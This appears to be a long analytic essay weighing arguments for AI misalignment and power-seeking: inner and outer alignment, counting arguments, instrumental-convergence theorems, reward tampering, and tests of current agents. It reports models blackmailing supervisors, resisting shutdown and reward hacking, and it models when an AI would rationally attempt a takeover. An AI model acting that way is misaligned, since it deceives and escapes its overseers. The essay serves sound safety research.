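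The charge of invalidity seems to fail. A planner with broad knowledge of the world would be dangerous with a bad goal, and nothing in Müller and Cannon's argument shows that reflection would improve the goal. Bales and colleagues observe that many people in history reasoned well enough and threatened whole populations without any self-examination that changed them. But Häggström's reply fits an AI with one sharply defined goal, and real systems are likely to have looser goals. An AI with a mix of partly conflicting aims could weigh them against each other, as people do, and might revise some in light of others. The aims it ended up with would depend on the ones it started with, which come from training.

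### Two ways for training to fail

MIRI divides the problem of giving an AI the right goal into two parts. *Outer alignment* is the problem of choosing a training target that captures what the makers want. *Inner alignment* is the problem of getting the system to adopt that target.

OpenAI produced a well-known failure of outer alignment when it trained a system to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The designers rewarded the system for hitting targets along the course, which seemed a reasonable measure of racing well. The system found a place where it could collect more points by going in circles, crashing and catching fire, than by finishing the race. The training worked, but the score rewarded the wrong behaviour. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) gives a more serious example. A healthcare screening system learned to predict what patients would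 cost, as a proxy for how ill they were. Because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients, the system rated them as less sick than white patients even when they had more chronic illnesses.

A general-purpose AI's score often comes from people who judge its answers. Yudkowsky points out that human judges make predictable mistakes, so a system that learned exactly what they reward would learn the mistakes too. For instance, it would learn that an answer that fools the judge scores as well as a correct one.

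Bales and colleagues illustrate the inner problem with an experiment by Shah and colleagues, who trained a system to collect virtual apples and avoid attacks by monsters. It learned to pick up shields, which helped against the monsters. When the researchers moved it to a place with no monsters, it kept collecting shields, although this now only wasted time. The researchers had rewarded the right things. But where there are monsters, a system that values shields behaves like one that values safety, so both earn the same reward.

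Hadshar's review found strong evidence that AI systems exploit badly chosen targets, including a database of more than 70 examples. The evidence for wrongly learned goals was much thinner in 2023, because the examples were few, harmless and open to other interpretations. Researchers have had more to study since then, as agents have become more capable. MIRI nevertheless considers wrongly learned goals, the problem of inner alignment, more fundamental than badly chosen targets. King Midas got exactly what he wished for, but MIRI thinks developers are nowhere near that position because they don't know how to make a machine adopt a wish at all.

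### The evolution analogy

The main argument for expecting inner failures in powerful systems is a comparison with human beings. It has four steps.

1. Natural selection had, in effect, a single and very simple target, inclusive genetic fitness. It favoured genes that led to more copies of themselves, including copies in relatives.
2. It did not produce creatures that want to spread their genes. It produced creatures with many separate drives, each of which tended to help. A taste for sweet and fatty food was a good guide to nutrition when ripe fruit and meat were the richest things available.
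3. People then became clever enough to change their surroundings. They invented sweets that nourish nobody and contraception that separates sex from reproduction. The drives stayed the same, but they no longer tracked the target so well.
4. Gradient descent also selects for performance on a target, without writing the target into the system. MIRI therefore expects it to produce unpredictable proxies too, and expects these to come apart from the target as the system becomes more intelligent.

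*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, objects that the book offers this analogy between natural selection and gradient descent instead of testable evidence. The two processes also differ in specific ways. Natural selection can only change genes, so it can't directly change most of what an adult believes and wants, which develops during life. If a child learns to love sweets, natural selection corrects nothing until the child has left more or fewer descendants. Gradient descent corrects the network itself after each small batch of examples.

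Developers also choose what to reward, and can change the rewards when they see the results. For this reason, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has suggested animal breeding as a closer comparison than evolution, and breeders have produced some very docile dogs. Early humans also had no concept of genetic fitness, so they couldn't desire it, whereas a language model learns what honesty and following instructions mean before developers start rewarding either.

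MIRI concedes that deep learning is "much less random than natural selection", but argues that the two are alike in the way that matters, because both find simple solutions that barely work and then build on them. When critics say that gradient descent gives finer control, Yudkowsky replies that humans are the only known case of an optimisation process producing a general intelligence. In that case, he argues, the goals diverged from what the process optimised for, and only after tens of thousands of years in which nothing seemed wrong. He says that critics who prefer other evidence are citing cases in which no general intelligence appeared.

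One case shows that this can happen, but not that it will happen nine times in ten, particularly as nobody was trying to instil anything in early humans or checking how it was going. The divergence is also milder than the argument requires. There are now eight billion people, so the old drives have so far served reproduction rather well, though falling birth rates may change that.

Yudkowsky also makes an argument that doesn't depend on human history. A false belief makes a system's predictions fail, so training corrects it, and much the same methods of finding things out work everywhere. Nothing similar corrects a goal that matches the intended one in every training case but differs from it elsewhere. A system could therefore remain competent in new situations while pursuing a goal its makers didn't intend. How likely this is depends on which goals systems tend to acquire, out of the many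 that fit the training cases.

### The counting argument

One argument that an AI's goals would be the wrong ones relies on counting. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a forum post from May 2026, gives the general form: if there are many more Xs than Ys to draw from, and no strong reason to expect a Y, then an X is much more likely. Applied to AI, the argument is that only a tiny fraction of possible goals are compatible with human survival. The online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book makes a similar argument on a page about why a trained AI might pursue other ends. In its example, an AI that has learned to paint a barn red might prefer red barns, or it might instead like smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks from the owner. Any of these preferences would lead it to paint the barn, and it most likely has a whole collection of them.

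Carlsmith has applied the argument to *schemers*, AIs that behave well in training only as a means to some later goal. A schemer could earn high reward with almost any goal, while an AI that isn't scheming would need a fairly specific one. So among AIs that would earn high reward, there are, in some sense, more possible schemers than non-schemers. Carlsmith puts more trust in a vaguer version of the argument, which says that training could end in scheming in many ways, so the possibility deserves real weight. He admits that this version is "not especially principled".

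The machine-learning researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning proves something false. Their example is a network that learns to add two four-digit numbers. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers. In the experiment they cite, the network saw only 992 problems. If it gets those right, it could in principle give any answer to each of the remaining 99,999,008, so the number of functions that fit the training data perfectly is

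19,999^99,999,008 ≈ 10^430,096,561.

Such networks learn to solve problems they haven't seen, although practically all of these functions are useless at addition. Someone who counted the functions would wrongly conclude that the network must have memorised its 992 answers and would guess at everything else.

Ordinary training can avoid bad solutions even when they are within reach. Belrose and Pope describe work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to succeed on the training examples and fail on others. These bad networks lay close to the good ones, but ordinary training still produced a network that was right on 98.5% of unseen examples, where guessing would score 50%. Belrose and Pope conclude that the counting argument wrongly treats every possible outcome of training as equally probable. They put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously in future AI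 at perhaps 0.1%.

Defenders of the argument, including the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, answered that Belrose and Pope should have counted the settings of a network's weights instead of the functions those settings compute. In a network with 100 on-off switches, for example, a general rule for addition might need 40 switches in fixed positions and leave 60 free, while a table of memorised answers might need 90 and leave 10 free. Then 2^60 settings would produce the rule and only 2^10 would produce the table, so the rule would be 2^50, or about a million billion, times more common. Counting this way leads to the correct conclusion that networks generalise.

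The repaired argument gives more weight to goals that are simple to encode, and the intended goal may not be simple. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, observes that a list of goals starting with "aardvark" and "abacus" is far longer than a list containing only "helpfulness", and that the simplest goal of all would be something worthless, such as blackness. He also sees an important difference between learning goals and learning addition. More examples will expose a wrong rule for addition, because it gives wrong answers somewhere. But an AI that is capable enough and knows it is in training would have reason to behave well for now under nearly every goal, so more examples would not expose a wrong one. Byrnes grants that the counting argument has negligible force if there are other reasons to rule out this kind of scheming.

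A commenter on Belrose and Pope's post gave an example of training correcting a wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues trained a system on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the system learned to go right rather than to get the coin. When the researchers moved the coin in a couple of percent of the training games, the fault disappeared. Countless bizarre goals would also have fitted those games, but the system learned the obvious one, getting the coin. The same commenter noted that chatbots trained to follow instructions in English also follow them in other languages. This remedy requires developers to think of the cases that separate the right goal from the wrong one and to be able to stage them, and no one can safely stage the case in which an AI really could take over.

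Belrose and Pope also deny that an AI has a true goal behind its behaviour. They borrow a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor about whether a frog that snaps at a fly is aiming at flies or at little black dots. They think there is no fact of the matter, and that training needs only to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. This may be right about frogs, but the difference begins to matter when the frog meets a little black dot that isn't a fly, such as a lead pellet. A superintelligence would probably meet many situations that were not in its training, and would create some of them itself.

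The bare counting argument therefore fails, and the question becomes which solutions training favours. No one has shown whether it favours the intended goal in systems far more capable than today's. The evidence is too weak to support MIRI's confidence. It doesn't support a figure of 0.1% either, because refuting one reason to expect scheming doesn't by itself show that scheming is rare.

### Values learned from human writing

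Optimists also offer positive reasons to expect an AI's values to be close to ours. Belrose has written that developers are trying very hard to align AI systems, and that nearly all the data they use comes from people and is "dripping with human values and concepts". Grace adds that people, too, may learn much of what they value from examples. If so, an AI's values might differ from a given person's by about as much as other people's do, and developers could narrow the gap with more data. Grace makes an exception for an AI that understands its situation and only pretends to have the intended values, since its real values could be anything.

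Yudkowsky doubts that text captures so much of human thinking. In his view, words are only a surface trace of that thinking, and no dataset contains the thinking itself. A system could learn to produce the same kind of text by "utterly alien" means.

An AI can understand human values without being motivated by them. Older stories about AI often featured a machine that misunderstood its instructions, such as one that took "make people happy" as an order to drug everyone. Language models have made that failure much less likely because they are good at working out what people mean. MIRI's argument doesn't depend on such misunderstandings. An AI can give its developers the answers they want on an ethics test without having human values, just as a successful swindler knows exactly what the victim cares about. Pretraining rewards prediction, and a model that predicts human writing has to represent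 cruelty and fraud as well as kindness. The later stages of training largely determine which of these patterns shape its conduct.

Understanding does make the later stages easier. If a model already has a usable concept of honesty from human data, training only has to attach the model's behaviour to it, not build the concept from rewards. But the same data also gives the model a concept of what its judges will approve of. Wherever the judges make mistakes, that concept fits the rewards better than honesty does, so training may attach the model's behaviour to approval instead. How much that matters depends on how often the judges are wrong and how much damage an AI would do by seeking their approval.

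### How near a miss would be fatal

Yudkowsky sets a very low standard for alignment in the list on MIRI's website: "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment". He would accept an AI that performed some decisive feat of engineering with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. Arguing that alignment needn't be perfect therefore doesn't answer him, because he claims that present methods won't meet even this standard.

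Critics think an AI's goals might be good enough even if they don't exactly match human values. Grace points out that human values already vary. People disagree even after long reflection, and few think it would be a catastrophe if someone else's values shaped the future. An AI whose values fell within this range would be no worse. A wider range of agents outside it would do harm if they could but behave well because it benefits them, although Grace expects this range to be narrower for more capable agents.

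The traditional reply is that value is fragile. Yudkowsky once argued that an AI with every human value except a dislike of boredom might fill the future with one perfect moment repeated forever. Grace answers that leaving out a whole value is not a small error. A face without a nose doesn't look much like a face either, but image generators trained on photographs hardly ever leave out the nose. A child drawing from memory does, just as a person listing human values from memory might forget the dislike of boredom. A system that learns from large amounts of data makes different and usually smaller mistakes.

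The comparison with faces is fair for a system that produces typical examples of what it has learned, but less reassuring for one that searches for the most extreme example. Belrose and Pope's essay imagines a hospital planner that uses a trained classifier to estimate how likely each possible plan is to lead to a malpractice suit, then picks the plan with the lowest score. If it compares only a few plans, it should pick a sensible one. If it compares an enormous number, they expect it to choose something absurd, such as having staff clean the operating room for ever and never operate. Belrose and Pope find this encouraging, because the planner doesn't blackmail anyone or hack its own scoring. But the classifier's small errors, harmless when the planner compared a few plans, made the result worthless when it compared enough of them. How close an AI's values must be to human values therefore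 depends on how it uses them. An AI that mostly does what decent people do could tolerate a larger error than one that searches for the highest possible score on some learned measure of goodness.

Developers may also have an easier target than giving an AI human values. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith considers an AI that follows its instructions, which forbid rogue behaviour such as sabotage or copying itself out of its developers' control. Carlsmith is reasonably optimistic that people could write such instructions, but worries more that an AI which obeys in safe settings might stop obeying in dangerous ones. Yudkowsky also thinks that getting an AI to accept correction is less hopeless than giving it fully human values, but still expects the attempt to fail. He compares it to training a system on arithmetic until it understands the subject, then trying to make it believe, as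 a special exception, that 222 + 222 = 555. The comparison works only if having goals leads to resisting human control as surely as 222 + 222 equals 444.

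## Would wrong goals lead it to seek power?

The usual argument for expecting an AI to resist human control is that an agent can do more towards almost any goal if it has money, knowledge and time, and can do nothing more once someone switches it off. This argument doesn't assume that the AI is malicious. Steve Omohundro made it in his 2008 paper, "The Basic AI Drives", where he used "drive" to mean a tendency that an advanced system would show unless its designers explicitly counteracted it. His list of drives included protecting itself, acquiring resources, improving itself and keeping its goals as they are.

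Bostrom gave the idea its standard form in 2012. He defined a convergent instrumental value as something that would make an agent more likely to get what it ultimately wants, for many different goals and in many circumstances, and inferred that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such values. Bales and colleagues give the example of a system whose goal is to prove theorems. Money isn't part of that goal, but it would pay for research assistants, or for computers to search through possible proofs. There are exceptions, such as an agent whose goal is to do nothing, which has little use for resources.

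The case is weaker for some items on Omohundro's list than for others. Bales and colleagues cite an argument by Peter Salib that an AI might avoid improving itself because it may be unable to control the improved version's goals, the same problem its makers have with it.

Keeping its goals looks useful to an agent too, since one that stops wanting paperclips will make fewer of them. But Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) that an agent can drop a goal without being irrational, because it is then no longer neglecting the means to anything it wants. Their argument is more convincing for an agent that changes its own goals than for one whose engineers plan to change them tomorrow. The second agent still wants paperclips today, and stopping the engineers is a way to get them.

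### Useful, wanted, and wanted at any cost

In his definition, Bostrom goes from what would help an agent to what the agent will do. The philosopher David Thorstad thinks this step needs its own argument, and he separates three claims in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024).

1. Power would help an agent achieve most goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents would therefore pursue power.
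3. They would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad's attitude to money shows how much these claims differ. Money would help with many of his goals, and he hopes to receive his salary every month. But he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. So the first two claims are true of Thorstad and money, but nothing in his case corresponds to the third. MIRI holds that building a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous, and that view requires something like the third claim.

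Gaining power also doesn't always mean taking it from someone else. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) imagines friends ordering a pizza who would all accept whatever topping any one of them suggested. Each has complete power over the order, and nobody has lost any. But Tarsney also points out that power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't defer to each other. A misaligned AI and its makers would often be in that position.

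### Counting the outcomes

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, final published version 2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues made the best-known attempt to turn instrumental convergence into mathematics. They model the world as a set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another and a reward for being in each. An optimal policy is a way of acting that collects the most reward over time. They keep the states and actions fixed and ask what optimal policies look like across the many ways of assigning rewards.

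A small example contains most of the idea. An agent can switch itself off for good, or it can move to a junction from which it can reach k other outcomes and stay in whichever it likes best. It cares only about where it ends up. Suppose we know nothing about its goals, so that every ranking of the k + 1 outcomes is equally likely. The agent switches off only if being off is at the top of its ranking, and each outcome has the same chance, 1/(k + 1), of being there. So

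P(stays on) = 1 − 1/(k + 1) = k/(k + 1).

The probability that the agent stays on is 50% with one outcome other than shutdown, 90% with nine, and 99% with 99. The agent usually stays on, even though it has no survival instinct, because most of the things it might want require it to stay on.

The theorem applies to any assignment of rewards and counts the ways to shuffle those rewards among the states, so it doesn't require every ranking to be equally likely. For example, the rewards 3, 2 and 1 can go to "off" and two other outcomes in six ways. "Off" gets the 3 in two of them, and one of the other outcomes gets it in the remaining four. More generally, suppose relabelling the states can make the options down one path match some of those down another, and the agent can't reach either set by a third route. Then at least as many shuffles favour the path with more options as favour the path with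 fewer.

Turner and colleagues define a state's power as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over possible reward functions. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, being switched off has a power of 1/2. A junction leading to nine outcomes has a power of 9/10, the average of the largest of nine random numbers.

An agent doesn't always move towards the state with the most power. If it cares only about its next state and rewards are random, it is as likely to switch off as to go to the junction. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives an example in which one move leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3. The second move is still best for two-thirds of random goals, because going through the more powerful state can be a detour.

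### When the goals aren't random

The 90% figure is calculated as if we knew nothing about what the agent wants. Developers do know something about this, because they train the agent towards particular goals, however imperfectly. How much this changes the figure depends on what training achieves, as two calculations with invented numbers show.

In the first, training gives the AI a firm preference for switching off on request in 99 cases out of 100, and leaves its ranking of outcomes random in the remaining case. If there are nine outcomes besides switching off, the chance that it stays on is 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.9%. Thousands more outcomes would raise this only to about 1%.

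In the second, training merely tilts the ranking, so that being off is w times as likely to come top as any other single outcome. Then

P(stays on) = k/(k + w).

If w is 81 and there are nine other outcomes, the agent stays on with probability 9/90, or 10%. If it becomes more capable and can reach 8,100 other outcomes, the probability rises to 8,100/8,181, or about 99%. The tilt that made the weaker system fairly safe would be nearly useless in the stronger one. Training could also tilt the ranking against shutdown, because it rewards finished tasks and an agent switched off halfway doesn't finish its task. If w is 0.1, even the agent with nine other outcomes stays on about 99% of the time.

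Optimists about training expect something like the first calculation, in which the AI learns to accept shutdown whatever else it could be doing. Pessimists expect something like the second, in which accepting shutdown was only the best of the options that came up in training. The theorem can't settle who is right, because it concerns what is optimal for a given reward function, not what a trained network learns.

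Turner now thinks that people, including himself, misapplied the result. In a note on his post *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, he calls it a misconception to treat a reward function as the AI's goal. A reward often works more like a setting for how strongly each example changes the network, and in his phrase it "chisels circuits into the AI". The behavior that would be optimal under most reward functions may therefore be a poor guide to what systems trained on them will do.

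Turner has also conceded a point to a critic who told him it was misguided to think about optimal policies at all. The critic argued that a human with the optimal policy for reproducing would probably be born knowing an enormous amount, and that we can learn nothing from this about how real people behave. Turner still thinks we can learn something from the theorems about an AI that plans within its own model of the world, using its own utility function. The theorems don't cover whether training produces such an AI, or which utility function it would have.

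### Dreamland

Thorstad shows how much the counting depends on how the options are described. He replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can move among but never leave, doing something like counting sheep in each. In the example above, if Dreamland has 90 states and there are nine outcomes outside it, a random ranking puts a Dreamland state on top with probability 90/99, or 91%. By the same reasoning that showed that most agents would refuse to switch off, most agents would now choose to enter Dreamland.

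Defenders of the theorem could accept this, but then telling AI systems about Dreamland would be enough to remove the danger. Or they could answer that no sensible agent would treat 90 ways of counting sheep as 90 separate prizes. That is surely right, but then we have to know how the agent values its options before we can count them, and this applies to the single "off" state too. The objection defeats the counting argument but not Omohundro's informal one, because being asleep would stop an AI from achieving a goal in the world just as being off would.

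Thorstad makes a similar point about morality. Someone who meets an old lady could help, insult, mug or murder her. Three of the four options are wrong, so a random ranking puts a wrong one first 75% of the time. That doesn't mean a passer-by with even modest moral motivation will probably harm her. Thorstad observes that existing systems reproduce many human moral judgements, so anyone who expects a superintelligence to lack moral understanding or motivation has to argue for it. The reasons for doubt in the previous section apply more to motivation than to understanding.

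An older model, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2015), divides the universe into regions, and an agent moves resources between them to maximise total value by its own values. The model doesn't rely on counting goals. As Thorstad presents the results, the agent will strip a region it doesn't care about whenever it can use the resources better elsewhere, and it will strip one it does care about if the gain is large enough. For example, if events in the human region can matter to the agent by at most 5 units, and it could gain 8 units elsewhere by stripping that region, it will not leave the region alone.

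Thorstad finds the first result unsurprising, comparing it to how he grinds coffee beans every morning because he cares little about them. As for the second, the designers choose how much weight the human region gets, and the model gives no reason to think they would choose a low weight. They could also forbid some trades altogether, as many moral theories do. The model is more worrying if the AI is very powerful, because the gains from using the Earth's resources elsewhere could then outweigh any limited concern for people. But it assumes the agent would trade human survival for enough of something else.

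### When power is a default aim

J. Dmitri Gallow, another philosopher, used decision theory in *Instrumental Convergence?* to test the thesis for agents with random desires. Thorstad reports that Gallow found support for only a few tendencies. Such agents lean towards keeping their options open, preserving their present desires and leaving less to chance. Gallow doubts that these tendencies give an agent a reason to disempower people. Disempowering people might even reduce its options, by leaving it fewer others to interact with. Bales and colleagues point out that assuming random desires is equally unrealistic whether one is criticising or defending the thesis, so Gallow's negative results don't show that real AI systems would be safe.

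Tarsney is more sympathetic to the thesis. In his framework, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries over outcomes. If one option gives an agent every lottery that another does, plus others, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the first. If the extra lotteries extend the range in every direction, as a large sum of money might, practically any agent that cares about anything will choose that option, and will run at least a small risk to get it. Survival is a convergent goal in this framework because a living agent can nearly always do nothing, and so get whatever would have happened if it were dead.

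Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. A version of his proof with four possible outcomes compares two kinds of power, neither of which is more useful for every goal. The first lets an agent rule out any one outcome, leaving an equal chance of each of the other three. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving a 1/6 chance of each of the rest. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome is certain to succeed with the first kind of power, but has a 5/6 chance with the second. An agent that wants just one of the four outcomes has a 1/3 chance of getting it with the first and a 1/2 chance with the second.

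This difficulty fades as power becomes closer to absolute. An agent that could bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty would have almost everything that either kind of power offers. Tarsney concludes that such power would tempt most agents that maximise expected utility, unless they already expected to do very well without it or to lose a great deal by seeking it. In a world where many agents hold each other in check, as people do now, we may learn rather little from instrumental convergence.

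Tarsney adds that a 50/50 chance of the first superintelligence seeking power would be "more than enough to worry about". He is right, but those odds wouldn't support the conditional claim, which needs a probability well above 90% at every step. He also leaves open whether AI systems might be averse to power itself. If we know nothing about an agent's preferences, an aversion is no more likely than an attraction, so the possibility makes little difference. Developers who train for an aversion change those odds, but nobody knows by how much.

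In the forum essay *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, Arepo (October 2026) goes further than Gallow or Thorstad. Arepo, who disclaims expertise, argues that the definition has always been too vague to yield real predictions and that the idea belongs to a class of armchair forecasts with a very low success rate. The essay proposes replacing it with something better grounded in how AI systems work. The charge of vagueness is fair to much informal use of the idea, but less so to Tarsney, who states precisely when his version makes a prediction.

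### An agent that takes over its own reward

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in a 2022 article in *AI Magazine*. They consider an advanced agent that learns its goal from the rewards it receives. In their main example, a box displays how well the world is going as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward.

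The agent's experience fits two hypotheses about its goal. One is that it should make the number on the box high, which means improving the world. The other is that it should make the camera see a high number. The hypotheses predict different rewards if the agent puts a piece of paper with "1" written on it in front of the camera. Once it has tried this and received the full reward, only the second hypothesis fits. From then on it has reason to keep the paper in place and stop anyone from removing it. However safe the arrangement is, more energy and defences could make it slightly safer, so the agent would end up competing with people for resources they need to live.

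The argument depends on several assumptions, which the article sets out openly.

- The agent is at least as good as a human at thinking up hypotheses about how its world works.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty, and understands what it could gain from an experiment.
- It has no strong built-in bias towards the goal its makers intended over the one about the physical signal.
- The experiment costs little on either hypothesis.
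- An agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably do anything that no theoretical argument rules out, including securing its reward.
- A sufficiently advanced agent would probably beat weaker ones in a contest that it is possible to win.

Turner later rejected the assumption that a trained system will treat reward as evidence about its goal, or plan to get more of it. It needn't do either if reward only shapes the network during training. Similarly, a person can know that a drug would bring intense pleasure and still not want to take it. Thorstad also warns against confusing what training optimises with what the trained system learns to optimise. These objections apply less well to an agent deliberately built to predict its future reward and plan for it.

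The assumption about bias can also be disputed. If training data give an AI human concepts, as Belrose thinks, then "make the world go well" should be a more natural goal for it than "control what the camera sees". The assumption that the agent loses little by experimenting is doubtful when its makers are watching, since an agent caught covering the camera may not get to use what it has learned. The last two assumptions concern whether an AI would win, which is the next premise.

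Cohen, Hutter and Osborne don't think every advanced AI must behave this way. They mention designs to which their argument may not apply, including systems that imitate people or plan only a short way ahead. Their conclusion is therefore narrower than the conditional claim, and it is persuasive mainly for long-term planners that pursue reward.

### Pinker and Alexander on the drive to dominate

Many people suspect that the idea of AI seeking power projects human psychology onto machines. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) takes that view of tales about AI developing a will to survive. The view's best-known defender, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, argued in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that being smart is different from wanting anything. In his view, people link intelligence with conquest because the one highly intelligent species they know evolved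 by natural selection, which is competitive.

In September 2026, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate on AI. Pinker declined, but replied in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026). He stood by his description of most doom scenarios as preposterous, including the paperclip maximiser that uses human bodies as raw material. He also objected to treating intelligence as a single quantity that can grow without limit. He argued that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

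Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied in October that he needs only the ordinary sense of "intelligent". He argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that a later model will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the models will pass humans. He added that the models that are best at translation also tend to be best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without specific training in those skills. This is a strong reply about ability, particularly because Pinker had doubted earlier improvements that then arrived, but greater ability doesn't by itself give a model a motive to seek power.

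"AI 2027", a scenario Alexander co-wrote, illustrates the motive his side has in mind. Pinker (2026) opened his November reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, with a passage from the scenario in which an AI covers the land with factories and solar panels, then releases biological weapons because it "finds the remaining humans too much of an impediment". The AI kills people because they are in the way, and shows no sign of an urge to rule them. The scenario could therefore happen even if Pinker is right that intelligence brings no drive to dominate. His separation of intelligence from goals is very close to the orthogonality thesis, on which his opponents rely.

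An earlier version of the objection appeared in a 2019 article, "Don't Fear the Terminator", which argued that AI didn't develop a survival instinct because it never needed to evolve. Turner replied that this doesn't follow, since evolution can produce a survival instinct without being the only thing that can. He did credit the article with raising one good question, about why the objective that people choose for an AI must reward seeking power.

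If Pinker is right about drives, an AI would seek power only as far as its other goals made that worthwhile, whereas some people seek it even when it does them no good. But current models learn from human writing, which could give them human drives. Taylor (2026), in *Misguided power-seeking*, argues that the persona a model adopts and reinforcement learning could together give it a tendency to seek power for its own sake. If that model were excellent at hacking but poor at judging whether its larger plan made sense, it might take dangerous actions to gain power even with no plausible chance of success. Such an AI could do great harm well before any AI could take over.

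### When a takeover would be worth it

Suppose an AI does calculate, and values a successful takeover at 1, a failed attempt at 0, and continued work under human control at c. If an attempt would succeed with probability p, its expected value is p, so the AI tries, as the premise requires, only if p is greater than c.

The AI's attitude to risk affects c, the share of what it wants that it can get by cooperating. An AI that gets 95% of what it wants this way would rebel only if its chance of success were above 95%. Suppose another AI values every extra factory as much as the last, and could have a million times as many if it were in charge. Its c is 0.000001, so it would rebel even if its chance of success were one in 500,000. The two AIs might have equally mistaken goals, but the second would keep wanting more long after the first was nearly satisfied.

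An AI's caution gives less protection as the AI gets stronger. If p reaches 0.99, the AI that was 95% satisfied also has reason to rebel, and if it expects to become more capable, it can wait until then. MIRI's argument is about a superintelligence, for which MIRI takes p to be close to 1. Risk aversion would not be enough to stop such a system from taking control. The AI would have to gain almost nothing from control or object to taking it.

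Whether an AI would seek power also depends on how far ahead it cares about results. Suppose a takeover needs three years of preparation, in which the AI achieves nothing, and then lets it achieve ten times as much each year as before. If the AI cares about the next H years, cooperating yields H years' worth of results at its current rate, and a takeover that is sure to work yields 10 × (H − 3). An AI with a three-year horizon would cooperate, since the takeover would yield nothing in that time, but with a ten-year horizon it would get 70 from the takeover and 10 from cooperating. If the takeover has only a one-in-five chance of working and failure yields nothing, its expected yield is 2 × (H − 3), and the AI would need a horizon of more than six years before it would try. A more capable AI might need days of preparation instead of years, and then even a short horizon would offer little safety.

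Wrong goals alone are therefore not enough to make an AI seek power. An AI that prefers bad prose or flatters its users is misaligned but may have no reason to take control. The premise requires an AI that has goals about the state of the world that more control would keep advancing, plans further ahead than a takeover would take, and cares too little about human authority to be held back by it. Such an AI would have a strong reason to take control once it could do so safely. The theorems don't show that training tends to produce such an AI.

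## What tests of current AI agents show

Researchers can check some of what training produces by giving an AI agent a task and a chance to misbehave, then counting how often it misbehaves. The most-cited tests date from 2025, and newer models have since replaced the models used in them.

### Blackmail and shutdown

The most widely reported result came with the release of Anthropic's Claude 4 in May 2025. Claude had access to fictional emails from which it could work out that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown (Thorstad 2026, *Revisiting the shutdown problem*). Anthropic's study "Agentic Misalignment" then tested models from several developers in simulated blackmail scenarios, and models other than Claude also resorted to blackmail.

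Nobody told the models to blackmail anyone, which is why people cite the result in support of the premise about power. But the researchers wrote the emails, and included both a threat to the model and a secret it could use to remove that threat. The models were also trained on human writing, which includes many stories in which somebody uses such a secret. The test therefore shows that a model may choose blackmail when it has a motive and an easy opportunity, but it is weak evidence of how often an agent would do so in ordinary work.

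Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at the nonprofit Palisade Research ran a simpler test of resistance to shutdown. They asked 13 leading models to solve a list of maths problems, and each model had to run a command to get the next problem. Partway through, they told the model that running the command again would start a script to shut it down. They counted the model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

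Thorstad doesn't find this surprising, because the researchers had told the models to complete a task and given them no reason to see the shutdown as anything but an interruption. The tests in which the researchers asked the models to comply with shutdown are more informative. Resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. When the researchers explained that the model should accept shutdown even if this interfered with its task, Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time. Its rate fell to 2% only when the instruction put shutdown above "literally any other instruction".

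Thorstad argues against drawing large conclusions from this because nothing in the test could cause significant harm, it was a single study of one task, and most of the persistent resistance came from one model. He suggests that the results for the other twelve could even be evidence against widespread resistance. That seems generous, since o3 and GPT-5 also resisted nearly every time until somebody told them not to.

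His other objection is stronger. Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining that they could comply by continuing to ask for the next problem. Resistance also vanished when the researchers told the models they were being shut down so that they could be wiped out and replaced by a more capable system. If the models had been trying to survive, this news should have made them resist more.

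This counts against a survival instinct, but the argument from instrumental convergence doesn't depend on one. A model that ignores a shutdown warning because it has maths problems left to solve behaves roughly as Omohundro expected. However, his argument doesn't explain why the model would stop resisting once someone says clearly what they want. The models in these tests seem to have been weighing one instruction against another, and most stopped resisting when it was clear which instruction took priority.

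### Cheating on tasks

A system is *reward hacking* when it gets a high score without doing the job, as the racing boat did by going in circles. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that after its researchers let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks during training, the model also misbehaved in ways that the training had never rewarded, such as sabotaging code for safety research.

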